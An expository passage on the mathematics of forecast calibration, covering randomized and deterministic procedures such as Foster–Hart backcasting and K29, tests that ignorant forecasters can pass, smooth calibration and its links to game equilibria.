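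Belot's proof uses a game in which two players write an infinite weather record by taking turns to add a finite number of days. The first player wins if the forecaster is calibrated on the finished record. By a known theorem, the set of records on which the forecaster is calibrated is meagre exactly when the second player has a winning strategy. The second player can win by following Dawid's rule on every turn until the average error in one of the two groups exceeds one quarter. This always happens eventually, however good the earlier record was, because each day adds an error of at least one half to one of the groups, always in the same direction for that group. Since it happens on every one of the second player's turns, at least one of the averages does not converge to zero.

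But a meagre set can have probability 1. If a fair coin decides the weather, for example, someone who says 50% every day will almost certainly be calibrated. So Belot's theorem doesn't show that forecasters usually fail in practice. It does undercut the Bayesian's certainty, because the failures are topologically typical even though the Bayesian gives them probability 0.

### Hedging between neighbouring forecasts

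Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against Nature and found that randomizing reverses the result. A forecaster who randomizes each day's forecast can make the calibration error as small as desired, whatever the weather. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared seven years after the first technical report.

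The simplest known procedure comes from Foster and Hart. The forecaster uses only the numbers 0, 1/*N*, 2/*N*, ..., 1. For each number *c* on this grid, the forecaster records the error

*e*(*c*) = *ȳ*(*c*) − *c*,

the frequency of rain on the days with forecast *c*, minus *c* itself. A positive error means that it rained more often than forecast. Unused numbers have an error of zero. Each morning the forecaster does the following:

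1. If some number on the grid has an error of exactly zero, forecast it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring numbers where the lower one has a positive error and the higher one a negative error. Choose between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

Such a pair always exists. If no error is zero, the error must be positive at 0 and negative at 1, because the frequency of rain can't be below 0 or above 1. So the sign must switch from positive to negative somewhere between 0 and 1.

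Suppose the grid has steps of 10%. It has rained on 48% of the days when the forecast was 40%, an error of +0.08, and on 46% of the days when the forecast was 50%, an error of −0.04. The second error is half as large, so the forecaster says 50% with probability 2/3 and 40% with probability 1/3.

If it rains today, a forecast of 40% makes the record at 40% worse, while a forecast of 50% improves the record at 50%. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. To see how they balance, multiply the existing error by today's error, *e*(*c*)(*y* − *c*), where *y* is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The product is positive when today's error adds to the old one and negative when it offsets it. Its expected value is

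- rain: 1/3 × 0.08 × 0.6 + 2/3 × (−0.04) × 0.5 ≈ 0.0027,
- no rain: 1/3 × 0.08 × (−0.4) + 2/3 × (−0.04) × (−0.5) ≈ 0.0027.

The results for rain and sunshine are equal, so whoever controls the weather gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The small remainder comes from the 10-point gap between the two forecasts, and a finer grid makes it smaller. In general, the expected product equals the expected size of *e*(*c*) divided by 2*N* in both cases.

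The rest of the proof adds up these effects over time. Give each number on the grid a score of *n*(*c*)*e*(*c*)², the number of times it was used multiplied by its squared error. Using *c* once more changes its score by

2*e*(*c*)(*y* − *c*) − *e*(*c*)² + (*y* − *ȳ*(*c*))²/(*n*(*c*) + 1).

The last term is at most 1/(*n*(*c*) + 1). Over *T* days these terms add up to at most 1 + ln *T* for each number on the grid, which becomes negligible compared with *T*. By the previous paragraph, the expected value of the first two terms is the expected value of |*e*|/*N* − *e*². This expression is largest when |*e*| = 1/(2*N*), where it equals 1/(4*N*²). The expected total score after *T* days is therefore at most

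*T*/(4*N*²) + (*N* + 1)(1 + ln *T*).

The total score divided by *T* is the average squared error, which is at least *K*². As *T* grows, the bound on the expected value of *K* falls to 1/(2*N*), which is half a percentage point for forecasts in steps of 1%.

The proof does not assume that the weather follows a pattern or has probabilities of its own. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting", because the forecaster only repairs the past record and has no view about tomorrow. The method also uses very little randomness. An earlier procedure of this kind also chooses between two neighbouring numbers. Foster (1999) writes in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* that "the randomization only hides the last digit of the forecast", and describes the procedure as almost identical to the first one, from 1991.

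### The minimax proof

In 1995, Hart found a shorter proof that a suitable strategy exists, but it does not construct one. Hart calls the adversary who controls the weather the *rainmaker*. The number of days *T* is fixed, and the forecaster chooses from *N* evenly spaced numbers, each at the middle of an interval of width 1/*N*. Both players therefore have finitely many strategies, and the forecaster wants to keep *K* small.

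Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. Each day, the forecaster can then work out the probability of rain, given everything that has happened so far, and round it to the nearest available number.

The remaining error comes from rounding and chance. Rounding contributes at most 1/(2*N*). Chance contributes because the frequency of rain will differ somewhat from its probability. On *n* days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expected value by at most √*n*/2. The total over all *N* forecasts is largest when the forecaster uses each equally often, which gives √(*NT*)/2, or √(*N*/*T*)/2 per day. After *N*³ days this is also 1/(2*N*), so the expected value of *K* is at most 1/*N*. With ten possible forecasts, the expected error is at most 10% after a thousand days.

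So the forecaster has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies. This doesn't generally imply that a single strategy is good against all of them, just as everyone having a mother doesn't imply that one person is everyone's mother. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the inference is valid for games with finitely many strategies, provided that the players may choose among them at random. The forecaster can therefore guarantee an expected error of 1/*N* without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

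Randomization is essential here too. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ. Either player can win if it knows the other's choice in advance, but neither has a fixed choice that always wins.

### What the rainmaker may see

In both proofs, the rainmaker may know the forecaster's procedure, all past weather and all past forecasts, including how each random choice came out. The rainmaker can therefore calculate the probability of each possible forecast today, but must choose the weather without knowing which forecast is drawn.

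If the rainmaker sees today's number before choosing the weather, the guarantee no longer holds. In the example with steps of 10%, the rainmaker can make it rain after a forecast of 40% and keep it dry after 50%, so the error grows whichever number the forecaster draws. More generally, the rainmaker can apply Dawid's rule to the announced number. All days with the same forecast then have the same weather, so the gap is always at least one half, and so is *K*. This works against every randomized procedure, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the forecaster chose the number.

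People can still read the forecast in the morning and decide whether to carry an umbrella, as long as the weather doesn't respond to that day's number. A bank run or an election may well respond to the forecast, so randomizing doesn't protect the forecaster there. Foster and Hart show that deterministic forecasts can pass tests even when they are disclosed before the outcome, but only smooth tests, which treat nearby forecasts almost alike.

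### A fixed level of rounding

The procedure on a fixed grid leaves an error of up to 1/(2*N*). V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, shows that no cleverer use of the same grid can remove it. Suppose the possible forecasts on each day are at least a fixed distance Δ apart. The rainmaker, who sees the probability of each forecast but not the draw, keeps the day dry if a forecast above one half is more likely than not, and otherwise makes it rain.

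Forecasts above one half are "high" and the others are "low". On a dry day, every forecast overshoots. The high ones are more likely than the low ones and overshoot by at least Δ more, so the expected overshoot in the high group exceeds that in the low group by at least Δ/2. On a rainy day, the low forecasts undershoot by more, and again the difference is at least Δ/2. Both kinds of day move the groups' total errors apart in the same direction. In the long run the totals are at least Δ*T*/2 apart, so at least one of them is Δ*T*/4 or larger in size.

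With forecasts in steps of 10%, one group is therefore off by at least 2.5 percentage points per day. On a grid with spacing Δ, the two groups' errors add up to at least Δ/2, which is the limit that Foster and Hart's procedure reaches. So their procedure is as good as any on such a grid, and shrinking the error to zero requires ever finer forecasts.

This hardly matters in practice, because nobody needs a weather forecast accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point, but it matters more in theory. Vovk and Glenn Shafer had proved that a randomizing forecaster can pass any countable set of well-behaved statistical tests, and V'yugin's result shows that this forecaster must use unlimited precision. With a fixed number of digits, keeping the last one secret is enough for approximate calibration but not for perfect calibration.

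### How fast the error can shrink

A forecaster who knows the number of days *T* in advance can choose how fine to make the grid. In the minimax proof, rounding contributes about *T*/*N* to the total error *KT*, and luck contributes about √(*NT*). A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the error from luck, because each number then has fewer days over which luck can average out. The best choice is *N* = *T*^(1/3), which gives a total error of about *T*^(2/3).

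This remained the best known upper bound for more than two decades. The obvious lower bound is √*T*, because when a fair coin decides whether it rains, even a forecaster who always says 50% has about that much error. In 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved that the rainmaker can force an error of at least about *T*^0.528.

*Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) improved both the upper and lower bounds. The upper bound depends on using new days to offset old errors. Suppose again that the forecaster knows today's chance of rain. If it has rained more often than a past forecast predicted, and today's chance is below that forecast, repeating the forecast will tend to reduce the error. The same is true if it has rained less often than predicted and today's chance is above the forecast.

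The researchers turned this into a game on a row of *n* empty cells, each standing for a small range of forecasts. The first player points to an empty cell. The second player may erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to the right of it, and then must put a plus or a minus in the cell. The signs represent errors that still need repair. The first player tries to maximize the number of signs that remain, and the second tries to minimize it.

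Dagan and colleagues proved that the second player can keep the number of signs after *n* moves to about *n*^(1−*ε*) for some positive *ε*, so a forecaster can keep the total calibration error to about *T*^(2/3−*ε*/18). They did not calculate *ε*, and their proof gives no practical way to compute the forecasts because it uses the minimax theorem.

Two papers filled these gaps. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gives an algorithm that keeps the calibration error below order *T*^(2/3) and takes on the order of *T*^3.5 log *T* steps in total over *T* days. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, found a simpler strategy for placing the signs and obtained the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288.

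| Total error over *T* days | Source | Value at *T* = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| At most *T*^(2/3) | Foster and Vohra | 10,000 |
| At most *T*^0.6629 | Dai and Fishelson | 9,500 |
| At least *T*^0.5439 | Dagan and colleagues | 1,830 |
| At least *T*^0.528 | Qiao and Valiant | 1,470 |
| At least *T*^0.5 | Fair coin | 1,000 |

The improvement to the upper bound is tiny in practice, but it shows that *T*^(2/3) is not optimal. The optimal exponent lies between 0.544 and 0.663. For smooth tests, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) closes the gap by showing that the best possible error is of order √*T*.

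The lower bound from Dagan and colleagues is surprising because it holds even for an oblivious rainmaker, who never looks at a forecast. Some of the difficulty of calibration therefore comes from having to keep many separate records accurate at once, not from the environment reacting to the forecasts.

### Passing without knowing anything

The procedure that randomizes between neighbouring forecasts uses only its past forecasts and their outcomes. It requires no knowledge of weather and would work equally well for elections or football matches. So a calibrated record is no evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the weather.

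This objection seems right, within limits. A traveller can still use a calibrated forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella, but the forecaster's record alone is not enough to infer expertise.

A natural response is to make the test harder. An inspector might check the forecasts only on Mondays, or only after three dry days in a row. Lehrer calls such a plan a checking rule. The inspector uses the weather so far to decide whether to check the next forecast and which event to check it against. The forecaster passes if, over the days checked, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event shrinks to zero.

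Lehrer proves that for any countable set of checking rules, one forecasting method passes them all on every possible sequence. The set could include every rule that a computer can carry out, but the forecasting method is then not computable. The proof again makes each day's errors offset earlier ones, now across all the rules at once. This forecaster doesn't need to randomize, because the rules select days by past weather alone, whereas Dawid's example sorts them by the forecast. Later work by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra also covers rules that depend on the forecast.

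An even more general result by Sandroni covers tests that have nothing to do with calibration. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain it with two requirements for a reasonable test:

1. It reaches a verdict after a finite number of days.
2. It passes anyone who announces the true probabilities, with probability at least 1 − *ε*.

Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster who randomizes can pass any test that meets both requirements, with probability at least 1 − *ε* on every sequence. The proof again uses the minimax theorem. The second requirement guarantees that a forecaster who knew the random process behind the weather could pass by announcing its true probabilities. Since every process therefore has a good reply, the theorem gives a single randomized strategy that is good against all of them. The inspector gains nothing by secretly choosing a test at random from a set of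 reasonable ones, because the mixture is itself a reasonable test.

Scoring rules don't solve the problem either. Log loss can show which of two forecasters did better. But to tell whether a single forecaster knows the true probabilities, the inspector would need to know what score those probabilities would get. That depends on how unpredictable the weather is, which the inspector doesn't know.

### A test that ignorance cannot pass

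Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed a different kind of test. At the start, the forecaster gives the inspector a probability of rain after every possible record. These probabilities define a distribution *P* over infinite sequences of weather. The inspector assigns to each *P* a meagre set of sequences that has probability 1 under *P*, and the forecaster passes if the actual weather is in that set.

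If *P* is a fair coin, for example, the set might contain the sequences in which half the days are rainy in the long run. If the weather follows *P*, the forecaster passes with probability 1. Someone who guesses a distribution passes only on a meagre set of sequences.

A forecaster could still choose *P* at random, and Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that this can defeat some tests of this type. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, construct a test that random choice can't defeat. They use a Lusin set *L*, an uncountable set of sequences whose meagre subsets are all countable, and change the test so that a sequence in *L* counts as a pass only if *P* gives that sequence positive probability.

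Someone who announces the true distribution still passes with probability 1, because the change removes only countably many sequences from the passing set, each with probability zero. An ignorant forecaster who draws *P* at random has a chance of passing on a given sequence in *L* only if there is a positive chance of drawing a *P* that gives that sequence positive probability. In that case, the average of *P* over all possible draws also gives the sequence positive probability. This average is a single distribution, so it can give positive probability to only countably many sequences, since their probabilities add up to at most 1. The ignorant forecaster fails with certainty on all the other sequences in *L*, which together form a non-meagre set.

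A serious drawback of the test is that it uses forecasts for situations that never arise, so it cannot be applied with only a record of actual forecasts and outcomes. This requirement is hard to avoid. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that meets three conditions: it uses only the forecasts actually made, it has a high probability of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and it announces each failure within a finite time. Eran Shmaya later proved the result without the finite-time condition.

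The existence of *L* also depends on the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Olszewski and Sandroni found another test that needs only the axiom of choice, but it is still far from a procedure an inspector could carry out.

The test also can never confirm a pass, because that would require seeing the entire infinite sequence. Dekel and Feinberg give a version that detects failures in finite time, with a small probability of wrongly failing a true expert. But Foster and Vohra note that such tests may take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

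The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Dekel and Feinberg's proof implies that any random process that gives each single sequence probability zero, such as repeated flips of a fair coin, also gives *L* probability zero. Ordinary random weather would therefore almost never produce the sequences on which failure is certain. The test shows that no strategy for passing works everywhere, but this doesn't make it a practical way to detect ignorance.

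Limits on computing power offer a more practical way around the problem. Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a fast test in which the weather record encodes a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails unless they give high probability to the correct factors when they appear. To pass without knowing the process, a forecaster would have to factor such numbers. If no fast method of factoring exists, that takes much more computing power than the inspector needs to run the test.

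An inspector can also compare forecasters with each other. Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the others made particular forecasts. According to Foster and Vohra, an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing this test when a rival knows the truth, because the test uses the rival's forecasts, which the ignorant forecaster can't predict. Comparison may not help when none of the forecasters knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that in this case the forecasters can each produce false forecasts that pass a test designed to identify informed forecasters, whatever the weather.

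## Deterministic forecasts that pass every smooth test

A forecaster whose forecasts are public can't rely on randomizing, but can pass the test without it if the inspector relaxes the test. The rainmaker exploits the difference between 49.99% and 50.01%, so an inspector who treats these as nearly the same forecast removes the rainmaker's advantage.

### Separate bins for nearly equal forecasts

The calibration error *K* groups days by their exact forecast value, which makes it discontinuous. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* gives an example. If half the days are rainy and the forecast is always 50%, *K* is zero. Adding a different tiny amount to each day's forecast puts every day in its own group, with a single outcome of 0 or 1. *K* then jumps to about one half, although nobody who uses the forecasts would notice the change.

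Foster and Hart describe a forecaster who says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. It rained on 5% of the days with the first forecast and 80% of the days with the second, so *K* is about 0.33. But the forecast was close to 30% on all 300 days, and it rained on 90 of them, exactly 30%.

The remedy is to count each forecast partly towards several neighbouring bins. With bins centred at 30% and 40%, a forecast of 34% could count 60% towards the lower bin and 40% towards the higher one. A small change in the forecast would then change these shares only slightly.

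More generally, a smooth test gives each forecast *p* a weight *w*(*p*) between −1 and 1 and adds up the weighted errors,

Σ *w*(*pₙ*)(*yₙ* − *pₙ*).

The weights *w* gives to two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. The *smooth calibration error* is the largest total that any such *w* can produce. To check forecasts near 30%, for example, an inspector can use a *w* with a small peak at 30% that falls to zero on both sides.

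A forecaster can pass smooth tests even under Dawid's rule, where it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. Foster and Hart's forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The weather then alternates between dry and rainy, and every forecast is off by about one half. An inspector could detect these errors by weighting them by 1 when the forecast is below one half and by −1 when it is above, which gives a total of about 5,000 after 10,000 days. But that weight jumps at one half, so a smooth test can't use it. A smooth weight can differ by at most 0.0002 between the two forecasts, so the weighted errors on each pair of days nearly cancel, and their total after 10,000 days is at most about 0.5.

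Under a smooth test, the last digit of the forecast hardly matters, so the forecaster no longer needs to hide it. Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster who randomizes between two very close forecasts also passes smooth tests, even when the draw is revealed in advance.

But alternating around 50% works only against Dawid's rule. A general guarantee has to cover every environment, including those that react to the forecaster.

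### Levin's neutral measure

The idea behind the general guarantee is older than the work on calibration. Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory of prediction rigorous, proved a version of it in 1976. Vovk gives a short proof in *Predictions as statements and decisions*.

Levin's kind of test assigns a number *t*(*ω*, *P*) ≥ 0 to each outcome *ω* and forecast distribution *P*. A large value is evidence against *P*. If *P* is correct, the expected value of *t* must be at most 1, so a value of 100 or more has a probability of at most 1%. The test must also satisfy a weak form of continuity, which allows its value to drop suddenly at a point but not to jump up there.

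Levin proved that for every such test, there is a forecast *P* that keeps *t* at or below 1 for every outcome, so the test never gives evidence against *P*.

The proof is easy for a single yes-or-no event and a continuous test. Write *t*(1, *p*) for the test's value if the event happens and *t*(0, *p*) for its value if it doesn't. The condition on the expected value is

*p* · *t*(1, *p*) + (1 − *p*) · *t*(0, *p*) ≤ 1.

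If *t*(0, *p*) and *t*(1, *p*) are equal at some *p*, both are at most 1, and the forecaster can announce this *p*. If they are never equal, continuity implies that one of them is larger for every *p*. If *t*(1, *p*) is always larger, the forecaster can announce 1, because at *p* = 1 the condition reduces to *t*(1, 1) ≤ 1, and *t*(0, 1) is smaller still. If *t*(0, *p*) is always larger, the forecaster can announce 0 for the same reason. For more complicated outcomes, such as infinite weather records, Vovk's proof uses a minimax theorem.

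Among the tests whose values a program can approach from below, one is the largest, up to a constant factor. Applying Levin's result to this universal test gives a *neutral measure*, a distribution relative to which every outcome counts as random. But Péter Gács proved that no program can compute a neutral measure, or even approach one steadily from below or above. Levin's original definition of a test included extra conditions that reduce this problem but don't solve it.

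Like the Solomonoff–Levin mixture, the neutral measure is an ideal that nobody can run, so practical versions need a smaller set of tests. Foster and Vohra began the work on calibration without knowing of Levin's result, and researchers connected the two lines of work only in 2004 and 2005.

In 2004 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced *weak calibration*, which also uses weights of limited steepness, and showed that a deterministic forecaster can achieve it. Foster and Hart later proved that weak and smooth calibration are essentially equivalent. Also in 2004, Akimichi Takemura found a version of Levin's result for forecasts made one day at a time.

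*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) presents Takemura's version as a game with a third player, Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. Each day Skeptic can buy or sell tickets that cost *p* and pay 1 if it rains. Before the forecast, Skeptic must announce how many tickets *S*(*p*) to buy at each possible price *p*, and *S* must be continuous. The forecaster then names *p*, and Skeptic's capital changes by *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise.

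The forecaster can always prevent Skeptic from making money. If *S* is zero at some price, the forecaster names that price and Skeptic doesn't bet. If *S* is positive at every price, the forecaster names 1, and Skeptic buys tickets for the most they can pay out. If *S* is negative at every price, the forecaster names 0, and Skeptic sells tickets for nothing.

This turns theorems of probability into forecasting methods. For many of them, including the law of large numbers, there is a continuous betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich whenever the forecasts and outcomes violate the theorem. A forecaster who prevents this strategy from making a profit therefore makes the theorem hold, whatever the outcomes are. Logical inductors extend the idea to many traders who bet on statements of logic.

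### The K29 algorithm

The best-known method of this kind is K29, which adapts a proof that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1929. It uses a *kernel* *K*(*p*, *p*′), a continuous function that determines how much weight the forecaster gives to an error made at forecast *p*′ when considering forecast *p*. (This *K* is unrelated to the calibration error.) A typical kernel is close to 1 for similar forecasts and close to 0 for very different ones.

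On day *n*, the forecaster does the following:

1. For each possible forecast *p*, define *S*(*p*) = Σ *K*(*p*, *pᵢ*)(*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*), where the sum covers all earlier days *i*.
2. If *S*(1) ≥ 0, forecast 1.
3. Otherwise, if *S*(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0.
4. Otherwise, find a *p* with *S*(*p*) = 0 and forecast it.
5. Observe the weather and add the day to the record.

In step 4, *S* is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so by continuity it is zero somewhere in between. The forecaster can find such a point by repeatedly halving the interval. Vovk and colleagues look for a zero first and use the endpoints only if there is none, but the proof works either way.

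A positive *S*(*p*) means that past forecasts similar to *p* were too low on balance, and a negative one means that they were too high. The steps ensure that

*S*(*pₙ*)(*yₙ* − *pₙ*) ≤ 0

for both kinds of weather. In step 2, *S* is at least zero and *y* − 1 can't be positive. In step 3, *S* is at most zero and *y* − 0 can't be negative. In step 4, the product is zero. Today's error therefore never adds to the errors it resembles. The randomizing forecaster achieves this only on average and up to a small remainder, while K29 achieves it with certainty.

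For the rest of the proof, write the kernel as a sum of products, *K*(*p*, *p*′) = Σ *φⱼ*(*p*)*φⱼ*(*p*′). The kernel 1 + *pp*′, for example, has the two features *φ*₁(*p*) = 1 and *φ*₂(*p*) = *p*. Keep a running total of errors for each feature,

*Gⱼ* = Σ *φⱼ*(*pᵢ*)(*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*).

Then *S*(*p*) = Σ *φⱼ*(*p*)*Gⱼ*, and day *n* changes the sum of the squared totals, Σ *Gⱼ*², by

2*S*(*pₙ*)(*yₙ* − *pₙ*) + *K*(*pₙ*, *pₙ*)(*yₙ* − *pₙ*)².

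The first term is never positive. If *K*(*p*, *p*) is at most *c*, the second term is at most *c*, so the sum of squares is at most *cT* after *T* days. Each total *Gⱼ* is therefore at most √(*cT*) in size. A test whose weight is a combination of the features, *w* = Σ *aⱼφⱼ*, has a total of at most √(*cT*) times the length of the coefficient vector (*aⱼ*).

To pass every smooth test, the forecaster needs a kernel whose features can produce every smooth weight. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, use one that Vovk had derived:

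*K*(*p*, *p*′) = ½ min(*p*, *p*′)² + ½ min(1 − *p*, 1 − *p*′)² + 5/6.

Here *c* is 4/3, and every smooth weight has a coefficient vector of length at most √2. The smooth calibration error is therefore less than 2√*T*, whatever the weather, even if the rainmaker sees the forecasts. After 10,000 days, the error averages less than 0.02 per day.

Foster and Hart constructed another deterministic method, which uses only a fixed number of recent days and a fixed grid of forecasts and keeps the error per day below any chosen level. They later replaced its long proof with a short one and strengthened the result by showing that a single method drives the error to zero for every continuous way of dividing forecasts among bins.

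A forecaster can also get ordinary calibration from smooth calibration by computing a smoothly calibrated forecast and rounding it at random to a neighbouring number on a grid. For example, 34% becomes 30% with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4. These probabilities play the role of the fractional bins. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows more generally that one can derive the randomized results from the continuous ones in this way, by blurring Skeptic's bets until they are continuous.

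### Why the error can't be smaller

Flipping a fair coin *T* times forces an error of order √*T* in exact calibration, but not in smooth calibration. Qiao and Zheng showed in 2024 that a forecaster predicting these flips can offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts, which keeps the total smooth calibration error below a power of log *T*.

*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* describes a rainmaker who makes these corrections add to the calibration error. Let *R* be the total of *y* − *p* so far. When *R* is positive, the rainmaker raises the chance of rain above one half, in proportion to *R*, and the forecaster must announce a number even higher than that chance to bring *R* back down. When *R* is negative, the rainmaker lowers the chance below one half, and the forecaster must announce a number even lower. The high forecasts are therefore too high and the low ones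 too low, and a smooth test with weight ½ − *p* adds these errors up.

The forecaster could avoid this by letting *R* grow. But once *R* reaches √*T*/3, the rainmaker makes every remaining day rainy, and *R* can never shrink. If *R* reaches −√*T*/3, the rainmaker makes every remaining day dry. In every case the expected error is at least 9√*T*/155, or about 0.058√*T*.

### K29 against Dawid's rule

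How useful K29 is depends on the kernel. With the constant kernel 1, *S* is the total of all past errors and doesn't depend on *p*. Against Dawid's rule, K29 first forecasts 1 and the day is dry, so the total is −1. It then forecasts 0 and the day is rainy, so the total returns to 0. The forecasts keep alternating between 1 and 0, and each assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome.

The average forecast still almost exactly equals the frequency of rain, because the total error never exceeds 1 in size. Perdomo and Recht note that with the kernel 1, the method only repeats yesterday's weather. That guarantees a correct average on any sequence, and this kernel tests only the average.

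With the kernel 1 + *pp*′, the totals are the sum of the errors and the sum of the errors multiplied by their forecasts. The first eight days go as follows.

| Day | *S*(*p*) | Forecast | Weather | Error *y* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Dry | −1 |
| 2 | −1 − *p* | 0 | Rain | 1 |
| 3 | −*p* | 0 | Rain | 1 |
| 4 | 1 − *p* | 1 | Dry | −1 |
| 5 | −2*p* | 0 | Rain | 1 |
| 6 | 1 − 2*p* | 0.5 | Dry | −0.5 |
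| 7 | 0.5 − 2.25*p* | 0.22 | Rain | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1.28 − 2.08*p* | 0.62 | Dry | −0.62 |

After five confident mistakes, the forecasts move towards 50%. They keep alternating above and below it, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. By day 10,000 they are within one percentage point of 50%.

The extra feature therefore provides a real benefit, which we can measure with squared loss. For any constant forecast *c*,

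(*y* − *p*)² − (*y* − *c*)² = 2(*c* − *p*)(*y* − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)².

The weight *c* − *p* is a combination of the features 1 and *p*, so K29 limits its total. The forecaster's squared loss therefore exceeds that of the best constant forecast by at most 4√*T* on any sequence. Against Dawid's rule, the best constant forecast is about 50%, with a loss of 0.25 per day. K29's average loss falls towards that level, whereas with the kernel 1 it stays at 1 per day.

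But K29 is still on the wrong side of one half every day. Vovk and colleagues discuss Dawid's rule for a version of their method with very narrow tests, and conclude that the forecasts must approach one half and that no observer who reads them with limited precision can detect the failure. An observer with unlimited precision could predict the weather perfectly by checking whether the forecast is above or below one half and expecting the opposite, but smooth tests ignore differences that small.

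Against Dawid's rule, a traveller who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% will carry it on all the dry days and none of the rainy ones. Foster and Hart argue that smooth calibration is nearly as useful as exact calibration, because someone facing a forecast close to the threshold is almost indifferent and can randomize. In this case the traveller needs to randomize. If the chance of taking the umbrella rises gradually from 0 at a forecast of 40% to 1 at 60%, the traveller will be right about half the time, which is as good as always carrying it. So the argument seems right for people who respond gradually to forecasts, but not for those who switch at a sharp threshold.

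On data that don't react to its forecasts, K29 can behave like an ordinary learner. Vovk and colleagues ran it on 1,000 simulated flips of a fair coin, and its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose again but lingered around 50%, where K29 had a long record of accuracy.

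### Two nearby forecasts instead of one

In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) keep exact calibration and relax the forecast instead. The forecaster announces two nearby numbers, such as 40% and 50%, and the rainmaker sees both. Each day is then recorded under the number closer to the outcome, which is the higher one if it rains and the lower one if it stays dry.

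The forecaster who randomized between 40% and 50% shows why this helps. It had rained too often on the days with the lower forecast and too rarely on the days with the higher one. If the forecaster now announces both numbers, a rainy day goes to the record with too little rain and a dry day goes to the record with too much, so the rainmaker has no harmful move.

Gupta and Ramdas measure how far the calibration error exceeds a fixed tolerance, which is half the permitted gap between the two numbers. They prove that a deterministic forecaster can make this excess shrink in proportion to 1/*T*. With a single randomized forecast, the best possible rate is 1/√*T*. After 10,000 days, ignoring constant factors, these rates give 0.0001 and 0.01.

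The gap between the two numbers must be limited, because a forecaster who could announce 0% and 100% every day would have a perfect record and tell people nothing. Gupta and Ramdas argue that when the gap is small, "30%, give or take a little" is almost as useful to most people as "30%". They also compare the two numbers to a dealer's slightly different prices for buying and selling the same bet. However, allowing two numbers is a larger concession than it looks, because the outcome determines which one counts.

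### Players who forecast each other

In a repeated game, each player is both a forecaster and part of the other players' environment. Each one predicts what the others will do and chooses an action in response, and the others are trying to predict that action.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that if every player makes calibrated forecasts of the others' moves and chooses the best response to those forecasts, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' moves may depend on a shared signal, and no player can gain by ignoring their part of it. A traffic light is an example, because a driver who sees green expects the crossing traffic to stop, so the driver's best choice is to go.

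A *Nash equilibrium* meets a stricter condition. The players choose independently, possibly at random, and each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2.

Kakade and Foster showed in 2004 that smooth calibration leads to Nash equilibria, and Foster and Hart later gave a simpler proof. All the players run the same deterministic procedure on the public record of the game, so they all have the same forecast *c* of everyone's next move. Each player then uses an approximate best response to *c* that changes continuously with *c*. The resulting combination of strategies is written *β*(*c*).

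Because the forecasts are smoothly calibrated, *c* must be close to the average play in rounds when the forecast was near *c*. That average is close to *β*(*c*), since *β* is continuous. In almost every round, then, *c* is close to *β*(*c*), so the forecast is nearly a fixed point of *β*. The players respond to *c*, which is close to what they are all playing, so each is nearly best responding to the others' actual strategies, and their play is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

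The proof depends on the forecasts staying calibrated when the players see them before acting, which randomized forecasts can't guarantee. It also applies outside games, where a smoothly calibrated forecaster must announce approximate fixed points most of the time against any continuous reaction function. In the bank run example, forecasts near any of the three fixed points would pass.

The players need to know only their own payoffs, which makes the result more realistic than theories in which everyone knows everyone's preferences. The assumption that they all use the same forecasting procedure is harder to accept. The deterministic procedure can also be slow, because it has to find fixed points in many dimensions, and computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for that. K29 avoids this difficulty when forecasting a single yes-or-no event, because it only has to search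 an interval. A randomized forecaster needs only linear programming, which computers do quickly.

### Defensive forecasting as a general method

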